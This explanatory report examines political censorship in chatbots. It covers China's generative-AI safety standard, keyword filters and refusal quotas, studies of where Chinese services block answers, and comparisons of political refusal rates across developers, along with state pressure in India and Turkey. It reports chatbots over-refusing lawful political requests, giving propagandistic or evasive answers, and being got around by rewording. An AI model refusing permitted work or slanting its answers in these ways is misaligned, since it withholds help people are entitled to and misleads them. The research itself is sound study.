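The numerical requirements for how well a filter must work come from a national standard, not from the measures themselves. The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published a translation. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek, 01.AI and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

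An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups. For each risk, a provider should prepare at least the following amounts of material.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | – | 20 | – |
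| Violating other people's rights | 7 | – | 20 | – |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | – | 20 | – |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. A fourth, "false and harmful information", may also be political, depending on who decides what is false. The other four are terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and anything else the law prohibits.

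Most of the remaining risks are ordinary safety or legal matters, including discrimination by sex or age, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation, invasion of privacy, and harm to a person's physical or mental health. The last group covers unreliable answers in services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

The list does not name chemical weapons or cyberattacks, two of the hazards for which American companies build their most elaborate detectors. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, an earlier version, a technical document from February 2024, advised developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or create biological and chemical weapons. The draft standard of May 2024 dropped this advice, and the final list does not restore it. A provider could still treat weapons as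 a threat to national security or as content that other laws prohibit.

Some of the overlap between safety and politics comes from translation. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. CSET usually translates it as "safety", but the drafters' own English title uses "security requirements", and subversion is less surprising on a list of security risks. Translation doesn't explain, though, why the same list also includes age discrimination.

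*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that AI safety in China means protecting the state's stability, not protecting users. That overstates the case for this standard, which also requires parental controls in services for children and says users should need no more than four clicks to reach the option that stops a company training on their messages. The report is more convincing about priorities, since the group containing the political offences has the most demanding keyword requirement and, together with discrimination, gets the heaviest testing.

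In early 2024, according to Global Voices, an academy under China's industry ministry developed an "AI Safety Benchmark" with 400,000 Chinese prompts that covered political correctness as well as users' psychological well-being and privacy.

### What the filters must do

The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500 (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The standard doesn't list the words themselves, so a provider has to work out what the authorities would want. Bit Wise reports that providers submit their keyword lists when applying for a licence.

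Providers must also build classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to cover all 31 risks. They use these to clean training data and to check the chatbot's answers. They may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard sets no accuracy target for the classifiers, and a provider could presumably train separate ones for, say, politics and pornography.

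Once a service is running, the provider must use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. It must also announce a limit on illegal or unhealthy messages and act against users who exceed it, for example by suspending them. The standard is less explicit about checking answers as they appear, but the 2023 measures require providers to stop illegal output, which gives them a strong reason to do so.

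Before launch, the provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and it updates the bank monthly. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test applies to the model's output before any later processing, and the rate is an average over the whole sample, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Regulators seem to accept that training alone will not make a model fully compliant and that filters will have to catch much of what remains.

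The refusal test is stricter. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering only the first two groups of risks, and at least 500 that it should answer. It then samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The 5% ceiling on refusals guards against over-caution, and few rules elsewhere set one. But the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A provider can't comply by having the model decline all of these, and the answers must not violate socialist core values. Together, the two requirements encourage providers to steer the model toward officially approved answers, which satisfy both.

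### How binding the numbers are

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding. Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, expected the standard to become binding in practice because providers use it to show that they comply with the 2023 measures. Providers test their own models or hire someone to do it, and the authorities run separate tests before granting a licence.

Regulators may demand more than the text requires. NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000–10,000 test questions where the draft specified 2,000, and to aim for a refusal rate of at least 97% where it specified 95%. But Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could conceal forbidden training data from regulators. CSET, in its introduction to the final version, also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter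 provisions in such a competitive industry. The numbers are better evidence of what the state wants than of how any particular filter behaves.

China may soon give these rules a firmer legal basis. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China has no single national AI law, and the announcement did not include a draft. The official said the work would draw on China's existing experience of governing AI, which suggests that the current approach would continue. The announcement gives no sign that the law would separate political content from other risks, but this can't be confirmed without a draft.

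### Five chatbots in March 2025

Ablove and colleagues recorded how such filters behave in live services. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. An automated browser typed these 240 versions into five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. It started a new conversation for each question, with web search available. The researchers ran the set five times on each service between 9 and 16 March 2025, for 6,000 tests in total.

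Users can't always tell from the screen where a block happened. An error message may replace the question before it reaches the model, or replace an answer the model has already written. The researchers therefore decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, and compared what the server sent with what the user could see.

Ablove and colleagues found blocking at three stages of a normal exchange: the question, the web search if there is one, and the answer as it arrives in small pieces. They counted only blocks from outside the model, so these figures exclude refusals and slanted answers that the model wrote itself.

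| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage, with its share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output, 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Input, 89% |

All five companies operate under the same national rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. This difference is consistent with each company writing its own keyword list. Doubao may not be the least censored of the five, because an external filter has less to block when the model has been trained to give approved answers.

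When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Baidu-Chat blocked only one question at the input in the study.

Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes retrieved web pages but stopped before writing an answer. Kimi did this 121 times on 30 questions, or in about four out of five runs per question. Baidu-Chat also stopped 38 times after showing what it would search for but before returning any results.

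Output blocking was much less predictable. Only 29 of 349 cases (apparently counting a question once for each service that blocked it) were blocked in all five runs. The filter acts on the answer, which the model words differently each time. DeepSeek was unusually consistent on "Who is the leader of China?", because a correct answer nearly always contains Xi Jinping's name.

### Text that arrived before the block

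Every service sent some or all of an answer to the user's computer before withdrawing it. In one test, Qwen's server sent a short, accurate reply naming Xi as China's leader, but in the end the screen showed only an error message warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". On some services, the answer was briefly visible.

The filters often withdrew answers that were nearly complete. On average, the answers they cut off were almost as long as those they let through for DeepSeek and Qwen, but shorter for Kimi. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes only a word or two.

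A block after the search stage also came too late to hide the source links, which averaged 27 per question for Kimi and 18 for DeepSeek. Some led to Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which China's national firewall blocks.

These records show what the server sent as well as what users saw, so they provide stronger evidence that a separate component removed the answer than the Financial Times report on Yi-large does. They do not show what that component was.

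The researchers ran the main tests from their university in the United States and found the same kinds of blocking in smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The five providers had evidently not switched their filters off for foreign users. Users in mainland China may face stricter filters that the study could not detect. The services also change frequently, so the results from March 2025 may not match what the companies run today.

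### Old methods in new services

Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still relied on "traditional, dated blocking strategies", the kind Chinese companies had used for years on chat messages and search queries. Keyword matching is the best-known example. A keyword list would explain why the same question failed every time at the input, and why a translation could get a different result. The researchers also found that every question blocked at the input contained words that triggered the filter on their own.

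A trained classifier could produce the same pattern. With a fixed threshold, it classifies the same text the same way every time, and guard models are also known to overreact to single words. A black-box test can't fully distinguish the two. Still, nothing the researchers observed required an advanced detector. A filter that withdraws a neutral sentence because it names the head of state is making very little use of context.

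This counts against the idea that modern safety research made the censorship possible. The companies already had a cheaper tool and knew how to run it, and the standard requires them to keep it.

Safety training seems to have supplemented the word lists. The models in the study sometimes declined a question themselves, in the style they would use to refuse help building a bomb, but on average they did so in only three of the five runs. A provider that answers to a regulator for every illegal sentence would want something more dependable, such as a fixed word list.

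### A dataset for sorting public opinion

A dataset of 133,000 items that surfaced in 2025 is better evidence that someone in China has used language models to sort political text. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server. China Media Project's *China’s AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small part of it. Each article comes with the same prompt for a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories.

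The categories run from culture and sports to politics. Military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. "Social developments" includes emergencies and social problems, which can set off public anger. Taiwan's political situation appears as an example under current affairs. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024.

China Media Project gave the prompt and an article to Ernie Bot, Baidu's general-purpose chatbot, which returned one of the listed categories. So the task needs no special detector, which supports the objection that a censor with a capable language model has little need for safety research. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote the study of five chatbots, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information more efficient and fine-grained.

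The prompt is meant to identify what an article is about, not whether it is harmful, so the dataset is not a harm detector in the sense used here. The stated goal is to supply "public opinion monitoring services". Such services watch for trends that might trouble their clients, who have included companies and local governments. Monitoring can lead to deletion, but the dataset does not show that it did.

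Nobody has established who owned the dataset. China Media Project links the server to Baidu, and parts of its article treat the company as the user, but it says it could not confirm that Baidu was the source and doesn't know whether a company or a regulator devised the categories. The dataset is good evidence that somebody prepared a large political sorting task for a language model, but it reveals little about who did so or what they did with the results.

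### Moderation on Chinese platforms

Social media companies have a larger job than chatbot providers because they must check what hundreds of millions of people write. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of this work, scanning posts, flagging possible violations and deleting banned material within seconds. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. The advertisements are evidence of what employers think they lack, but not of how many decisions people still make.

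Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, similarly reports that on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, software makes the first pass and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also describes an incident from September 2025, when a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A WeChat user then joked to a colleague about Xi and "immortality", and the message never arrived. A second user tried the phrase with the same result. This looks like a keyword hastily added to a filter, which would not have required AI.

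There is less evidence for the use of language models in particular than the headlines suggest. "AI" in these accounts covers image recognition, sentiment analysis and older classifiers that Chinese platforms adopted well before chatbots. Ryan and colleagues list language models among the tools the Communist Party uses to automate censorship, but neither their main findings nor Law's essay includes an estimate of how much of the moderation on any named platform a language model performs.

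Law also describes a weakness of censorship classifiers that researchers call the "authoritarian data problem". A classifier learns to detect dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment write fewer of them or switch to puns and code words. The more thoroughly a state suppresses dissent, the less data it has to train on. Adding posts from foreign platforms helps only a little, because people there write about politics differently.

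According to Ryan and colleagues, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI moderation systems to smaller companies, which need them because the law makes every platform responsible for its content. Like Netsweeper's customers, these companies can buy political filtering without knowing how to build it, but in China the state created the demand by law.

### A system with two purposes from the start

The word "repurposing" only partly fits the Chinese system, because the rules stated its political purpose from the outset. The 2023 measures mention subversion before discrimination or privacy, and a provider that blocks a question about Tiananmen is using its filter as intended.

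To some extent, the borrowing also went from censorship to AI harm detection, because Chinese companies applied their older political filtering methods to chatbots, under rules that also cover trade secrets and medical advice.

The word "repurposing" fits better in two respects. First, classifiers, labelled examples and refusal training are general safety methods, and Chinese rules give developers a reason to apply them to politics too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard. Second, the system is easy to change later, because the catch-all item on the list of risks covers anything a future law prohibits and providers already revise their keywords every week. An official who wants to suppress a new slogan can therefore rely on a routine update without repurposing anything.

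It is still unknown whether the same detector screens for both political and ordinary harms. Ablove and colleagues chose their questions for political sensitivity and had no comparison set of ordinary harmful requests, such as requests for bomb recipes. Messages in Doubao's traffic carried a numerical risk code, and every blocked message had one of four values. Sending Doubao both kinds of question and comparing the codes would show whether it labels them differently, although different codes could still come from one classifier.

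## Tests of what chatbots refuse to say about politics

Ablove and colleagues could see where Chinese services blocked an answer because they decrypted the traffic. Most tests of political refusals are simpler. Researchers send chatbots many requests, count how often each chatbot declines, and compare the rates between countries, developers or wordings. They can detect unequal treatment this way, but what else they can conclude depends on how similar the requests were in other respects.

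### The same flyer for different governments

In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts for Meta, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of whether chatbots criticise all governments equally readily. Researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems attacking governments and leaders around the world. The researchers sorted the countries into permissive and restrictive using ratings from Freedom House, which scores political freedom. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

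The requests came from an internet address in Australia and went to models running mainly in the United States, so the refusals reached a user in a country that allows such criticism. No single model could have produced the whole gap. If all ten models received the same requests, a 20-point average means their gaps add up to 200 points, and one model can contribute at most 100.

The refusals do not show that any state ordered them, and the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of what caused a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing laws against insulting the monarch. Claude Opus 4 replied that such material might put people at risk. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump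 or King Charles. The Board found no sign that these policies existed.

The researchers also asked the models whether people should support a government or protest against it. They found no significant difference in refusals between the two groups of countries. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and to advise against protesting under restrictive ones. They usually justified that advice by citing the danger to protesters, without praising the government.

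The Board says it cannot tell whether training data, later training or deliberate restrictions caused the gap. It used few prompts, and it reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's commercial services, which can apply their own filters. The countries also differ in ways other than their speech laws. Training data probably contains far more mockery of American presidents than of Saudi princes, which may make mockery of presidents easier for models to imitate.

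### Chinese, Russian and Western developers

Another design puts the same questions to models from different companies. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations.

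In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer could be disguised censorship, or a guess by a model trained on very little text about him.

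Pan and Xu tried to rule out innocent explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training text were the whole cause, asking in English should remove most of the gap. Refusals did fall in English, but by much less than the gap. If Chinese companies had weaker models, those models should also do badly on less sensitive subjects, but the gap shrank considerably on 30 such questions. This second test does not rule out censored training text, because such text would lack material on exactly the sensitive subjects.

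ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, came out before China's 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model and has academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) added Russian, French and Israeli models to the comparison. They asked the models for information about 2,371 political figures in six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, while China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others.

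Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but tended to leave out information about them. Noels and colleagues counted an omission whenever a model didn't mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. This is a reasonable way to look for silent censorship, but a weak one for China. The models agreed on an alleged crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, and most of the models were Western. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter than average, so they had less room for detail.

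Refusals can also be miscounted. When Gemini sensibly replied that there were two prominent men named Michael Collins, the AI judge in this study marked the reply as a refusal.

### Changing a few words

Models from different developers differ in many ways, so a more informative test keeps the same model and changes the request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four American models, four Chinese models and two small open models. King, Pan and Roberts had found that censors of Chinese social media often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots follow the same pattern.

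They first tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was larger for political requests in general, and found only weak support. They compared 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election, with 58 comparably serious non-political requests, such as help with cybercrime. The gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the difference from 18.4 to −0.9 points.

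This does not contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for facts that a censor would hide. The requests here were for help rigging an election, which a developer in any country might want its model to refuse.

The stronger evidence comes from 216 requests about lawful, non-violent political activity. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the place names and the name of the government. In one set, an ordinary citizen wants help concerning a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. When asked in English, the models refused these requests at the following rates.

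| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain a 62-point difference between nearly identical requests. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

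Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to research and write alone, and whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy. Among opponents of the policy, organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate from 41.7% to 65.7%. Among supporters, it raised the rate from 23.6% to 53.7%, so the models refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people peacefully in favour of the government. Averaged over all the political requests, organising added 27 percentage points and opposing the government added 15. Organising a charity book drive or similar event added only 8, so gatherings alone do not explain the increase for political organising.

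Collective action affected refusals more than criticism did, as King, Pan and Roberts would predict. But the Chinese models also refused 41.7% of requests from critics who were not trying to organise anyone, which is much broader than the selective censorship their theory describes. When Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could make the distinction even though their refusals did not follow it closely.

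Preliminary results support the last prediction, that strict models would not necessarily be hard to get around. The models refused many requests at first but answered them after the researchers reworded them.

Repeating the experiment in Chinese gave almost the same effect for organising, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank by 42 points. Part of the reason is that the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing, which they did in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

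### Keeping the subject and removing the provocation

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, by Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, used a different method to separate political censorship from ordinary safety. The researchers wrote 3,600 deliberately provocative political prompts, half based on tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries and half on questions sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its subject, asking only whether the model could answer questions about it, and counted any refusal of this neutral version as censorship.

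Complete refusals fell in all seven models. The rate dropped from 37% to 7% in GPT-4o and from 32% to 1% in Llama 3.3 70B. It dropped less, from 26% to 12%, in a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its R1 model. This suggests that the retraining made the model more likely to refuse a subject however politely someone raised it. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate on the neutral version, 27%, but 87% of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the rate was calculated from the other 13%.

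The neutral question may understate censorship, because a model can agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse to answer the first real question. The large falls are also hard to interpret, because rewriting the prompts removed abusive or threatening wording along with the political argument. A model might reasonably have refused the original prompts because of that wording.

### The same question in two scripts

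*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) used the two Chinese scripts to test whether Western models absorb censorship from their training text. Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script, but much more of the Simplified text online has passed through censorship.

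The researchers asked seven Western models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about more than 1,100 subjects sensitive in China and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns. In one example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its answer in Traditional Chinese described concentration camps and genocide.

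To measure such differences on a larger scale, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. It also distinguished Chinese state media articles from *New York Times* articles with 91% accuracy. For four of the seven models, it labelled significantly more of the Simplified answers as resembling censored text. Three of those four, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, showed no such difference on ordinary nouns, which makes a purely cultural explanation less likely. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, and the classifier labelled almost none of their Simplified answers as censored.

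The seven models also refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850 times), the opposite of what a censorship explanation would suggest. Most of the difference came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the largest category of refusals was sexual content. The researchers used a lenient standard, treating a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. Their evidence of bias is stronger in the content of the answers than in the refusals.

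The likely route is training data. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers often use for training, for text from 326 domains, including Chinese government and state-media sites. They found text from 325 of them. Developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm the link.

### Small samples and slanted answers

Frank screened 46 models, comparing their responses to sensitive questions about China with their responses to matched questions about Western countries. Each model's score was the percentage of questions about China that it censored minus the percentage of questions about Western countries that it censored. In a first run with 8 questions of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored +88 points, a DeepSeek model +75, and Baidu's ERNIE −50, so ERNIE seemed to censor Western subjects more than Chinese ones. With 32 questions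 of each kind, Kimi K2 scored +9, the DeepSeek model −3, and ERNIE +74.

With 8 prompts, a single answer moves the score by 12.5 points, and Frank attributed the early results to noise. Chance in choosing the prompts is unlikely to fully explain the results for Kimi. If the first 8 prompts were among the 32, seven extra censored answers would still produce a score of +22 unless the other 24 prompts leaned the opposite way. Day-to-day changes in the models' answers may also have contributed, as may connection errors, which made eight of the 46 models unusable.

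Twenty-nine of the remaining 38 scored within 10 points of zero, including all the leading Western models except Amazon's Nova, which scored +38. The others above 20 points were ERNIE and Qwen3-8B, both at +74, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan, at +21.

Frank also found that Alibaba's newer Qwen models had stopped refusing sensitive questions and gave slanted answers instead. An AI judge scored their Chinese-language answers on a scale from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (Communist Party propaganda that denies established facts).

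| Model | Released | Refusals, out of 16 prompts | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

On matched questions about Western countries, the same models scored about 1. Counting only refusals would make the 2026 models look like the freest of the four. The change also fits the incentives China's national standard gives providers.

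Sixteen prompts is a small sample, especially given what happened to Frank's 8-prompt scores, and refusals rose before they fell. The judge is another weakness, because a human reader agreed with only 14 of the 43 "politically evasive" labels it gave to a separate set of answers. Nobody checked the perfect scores against human judgement. The evidence for slanted answers is stronger, because human readers found propaganda in 94% of the Chinese-language answers they reviewed from Qwen2.5-7B and in none from Zhipu's GLM-4.

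A refusal also looks more like a safety measure if it depends on the question's tone, and more like censorship if it depends only on the subject. Some Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions, such as one calling Xi a dictator.

### Why Western models can look both fair and timid

Frank's results seem to clash with the Oversight Board's. Frank found that leading Western models were about equally willing to discuss Chinese and Western subjects, while the Board found that models from a group of mostly Western companies were much less willing to criticise repressive rulers.

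Frank's results and the Board's probably differ largely because the tasks differed. Frank's prompts asked models to discuss events and leaders, while the Board asked for material that people could use in a protest. In the Board's test, the difference in refusals disappeared when the researchers asked for opinions.

Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a model can answer questions about China freely and still refuse to help people protest there. Their published rates imply that the American models refused about 45% of requests to organise people in China, but only about 1% of requests that just involved researching or writing about the same Chinese policies. For requests to organise against a policy in China, the refusal rate was roughly two-thirds.

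The countries and models also differed. Frank's sensitive prompts were all about China, while the Board's targets included Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The Board's average includes DeepSeek. The Board also tested Claude Opus 4, while Frank tested Claude models from the Haiku and Sonnet lines. Frank counted any model within 10 points of zero as neutral, so a model in that range could still have a modest bias.

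A well-meaning developer could defend some of these refusals on safety grounds. Protesting is more dangerous in Beijing than in Lyon, and a model that has learned to avoid endangering people may refuse for that reason. But such a rule most protects the harshest governments, because they have made criticism the most dangerous. Concern for safety also poorly explains the reply about the King of Thailand, which cited the law rather than the user's safety.

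Researchers could help settle this by varying the target and the place of protest separately. For example, they could request a flyer against the Thai king for a march in Sydney, then the same flyer for a march in Bangkok. Concern for protesters would be a plausible reason if models refused only the Bangkok version, but a poor one if they refused both.

### Tracing a refusal to a detector

A user sees much the same refusal whether a harm detector blocked the request, training taught the model to decline, or the model learned too little from censored text to answer. A few results come closer to identifying a detector.

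Noels and colleagues separated refusals the model wrote itself from error messages and from stock replies repeated word for word across many conversations. Errors and stock replies suggest a filter outside the model. Gemini returned many more errors with Google's default safety filters on than with the adjustable filters off. With the default filters on, it refused most often when the person in question was born in the United States or another developed country. Each request was only for information about a named person, so a harm filter apparently blocked some harmless political questions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two runs used different versions of Gemini. Blocking questions about politicians from many democracies looks more like over-caution than an attempt to protect one government.

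Yadav and colleagues gave their provocative prompts to LlamaGuard 3, a guard model from Meta, which labelled 44% of them unsafe. The detector therefore flagged a good deal of political material, but 44% is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the original tweets had broken X's rules. Another Meta filter, PromptGuard, labelled 96% of the prompts malicious. That figure barely changed after the researchers mathematically erased the concept of politics from the filter's internal activations, so the political content probably did not trigger the label.

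In Liu and colleagues' classification test, Doubao refused about 85% of the time even to label the requests to mobilise people in China, although labelling them would not have helped anyone organise. A filter that reacts to the words of a message could explain this, but so could a model trained to avoid the subject.

Liu and colleagues could not determine which of three explanations accounted for the Chinese models' broad refusals. The companies may have set wide limits because they feared penalties, the models may have learned to refuse from censored text, or safety training on other harms may have made the models refuse political questions too. The third explanation would be the closest to the misuse of harm detection, although it could have happened without anyone intending it.

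Researchers could measure what share of a model's political refusals come from a detector by sending the same requests to the same version of the model with its adjustable filters on and then off. Even a clear result would not establish intent, because a model can give the same refusal whether its company is obeying a secret government request or has never noticed the model's bias. Evidence of intent has to come from documents or the people involved.

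## Pressure from governments and owners outside China

Outside China, the documents that can show intent are mostly court orders, official advisories, purchasing rules and company statements. Some officials have demanded that chatbots stop giving certain political answers, while others have demanded that companies stop slanting or withholding answers. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the changes came from within the company.

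### India's two advisories

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". According to datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories*, the junior IT minister accused Google of breaking Indian law and said companies could not use their AI's unreliability as an excuse.

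On 1 March India's IT ministry sent an advisory to online platforms. According to Nachiappan's *India’s Nimble AI Approach* (2024), platforms were to seek "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. They also had to label such models as fallible and show users a consent pop-up, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024).

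The advisory was weaker than a statute, but it warned of penal consequences. IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* notes that terms such as "untested" had no uniform definition. The ministry could therefore have held back a model because of its politics and cited reliability as the reason.

On 15 March, two weeks after introducing the permission rule, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required labels but no permission. Platforms still had to make sure nobody used their AI to produce content forbidden by India's IT rules, which ranges from obscenity to threats to national unity. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reports that the ministry still expected immediate compliance.

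Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem with Gemini's answer about Modi, but did not explain what it had changed. That March it also began limiting which election questions Gemini would answer in India. Google had announced such limits in December 2023, before Gemini gave that answer, so the advisory was not their original cause. Google could have imposed the limits with a classifier, a keyword list or a written instruction.

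### Turkey's orders against Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers many questions in public posts on X, Musk's social network, so a court can block a single answer as it would any other post. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked about 50 of them. Prosecutors said the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Such insults can bring up to four years in prison. Gülen (2025), in *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults*, described a block on the whole chatbot, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) makes clear that the order covered only some content. A minister said the government would ban Grok completely if necessary.

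X removed some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. In September 2025 another court ordered Grok's entire X account blocked, citing national security and public order. Nobody had enforced that order by August 2026. Blocking the account would not have stopped people in Turkey from using the separate Grok chatbot built into X.

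Turkish courts have continued to block individual Grok answers. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes four cases, not including the 50 posts from July 2025. The 12 posts concerned a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without taking the exam, alleged stock manipulation involving another deputy minister, a disputed university appointment, and claims about fake diplomas. The organisation dates the first case to February 2025, but Reuters described the July order as Turkey's first ban on AI content. Either the date is wrong or the earlier order had gone unnoticed.

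These later orders are easier to classify than the first. Some of the July posts were reportedly profane, and a state may sometimes restrict abuse. But allegations of favouritism and fraud by officials are close to the centre of what Article 19 of the international covenant protects, and calling them a threat to national security does not show the direct connection between the speech and the threat that the treaty requires. In the stock manipulation case, the court evidently treated the chatbot as another publisher of the story. It blocked the Grok posts alongside 177 news reports and other posts, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*.

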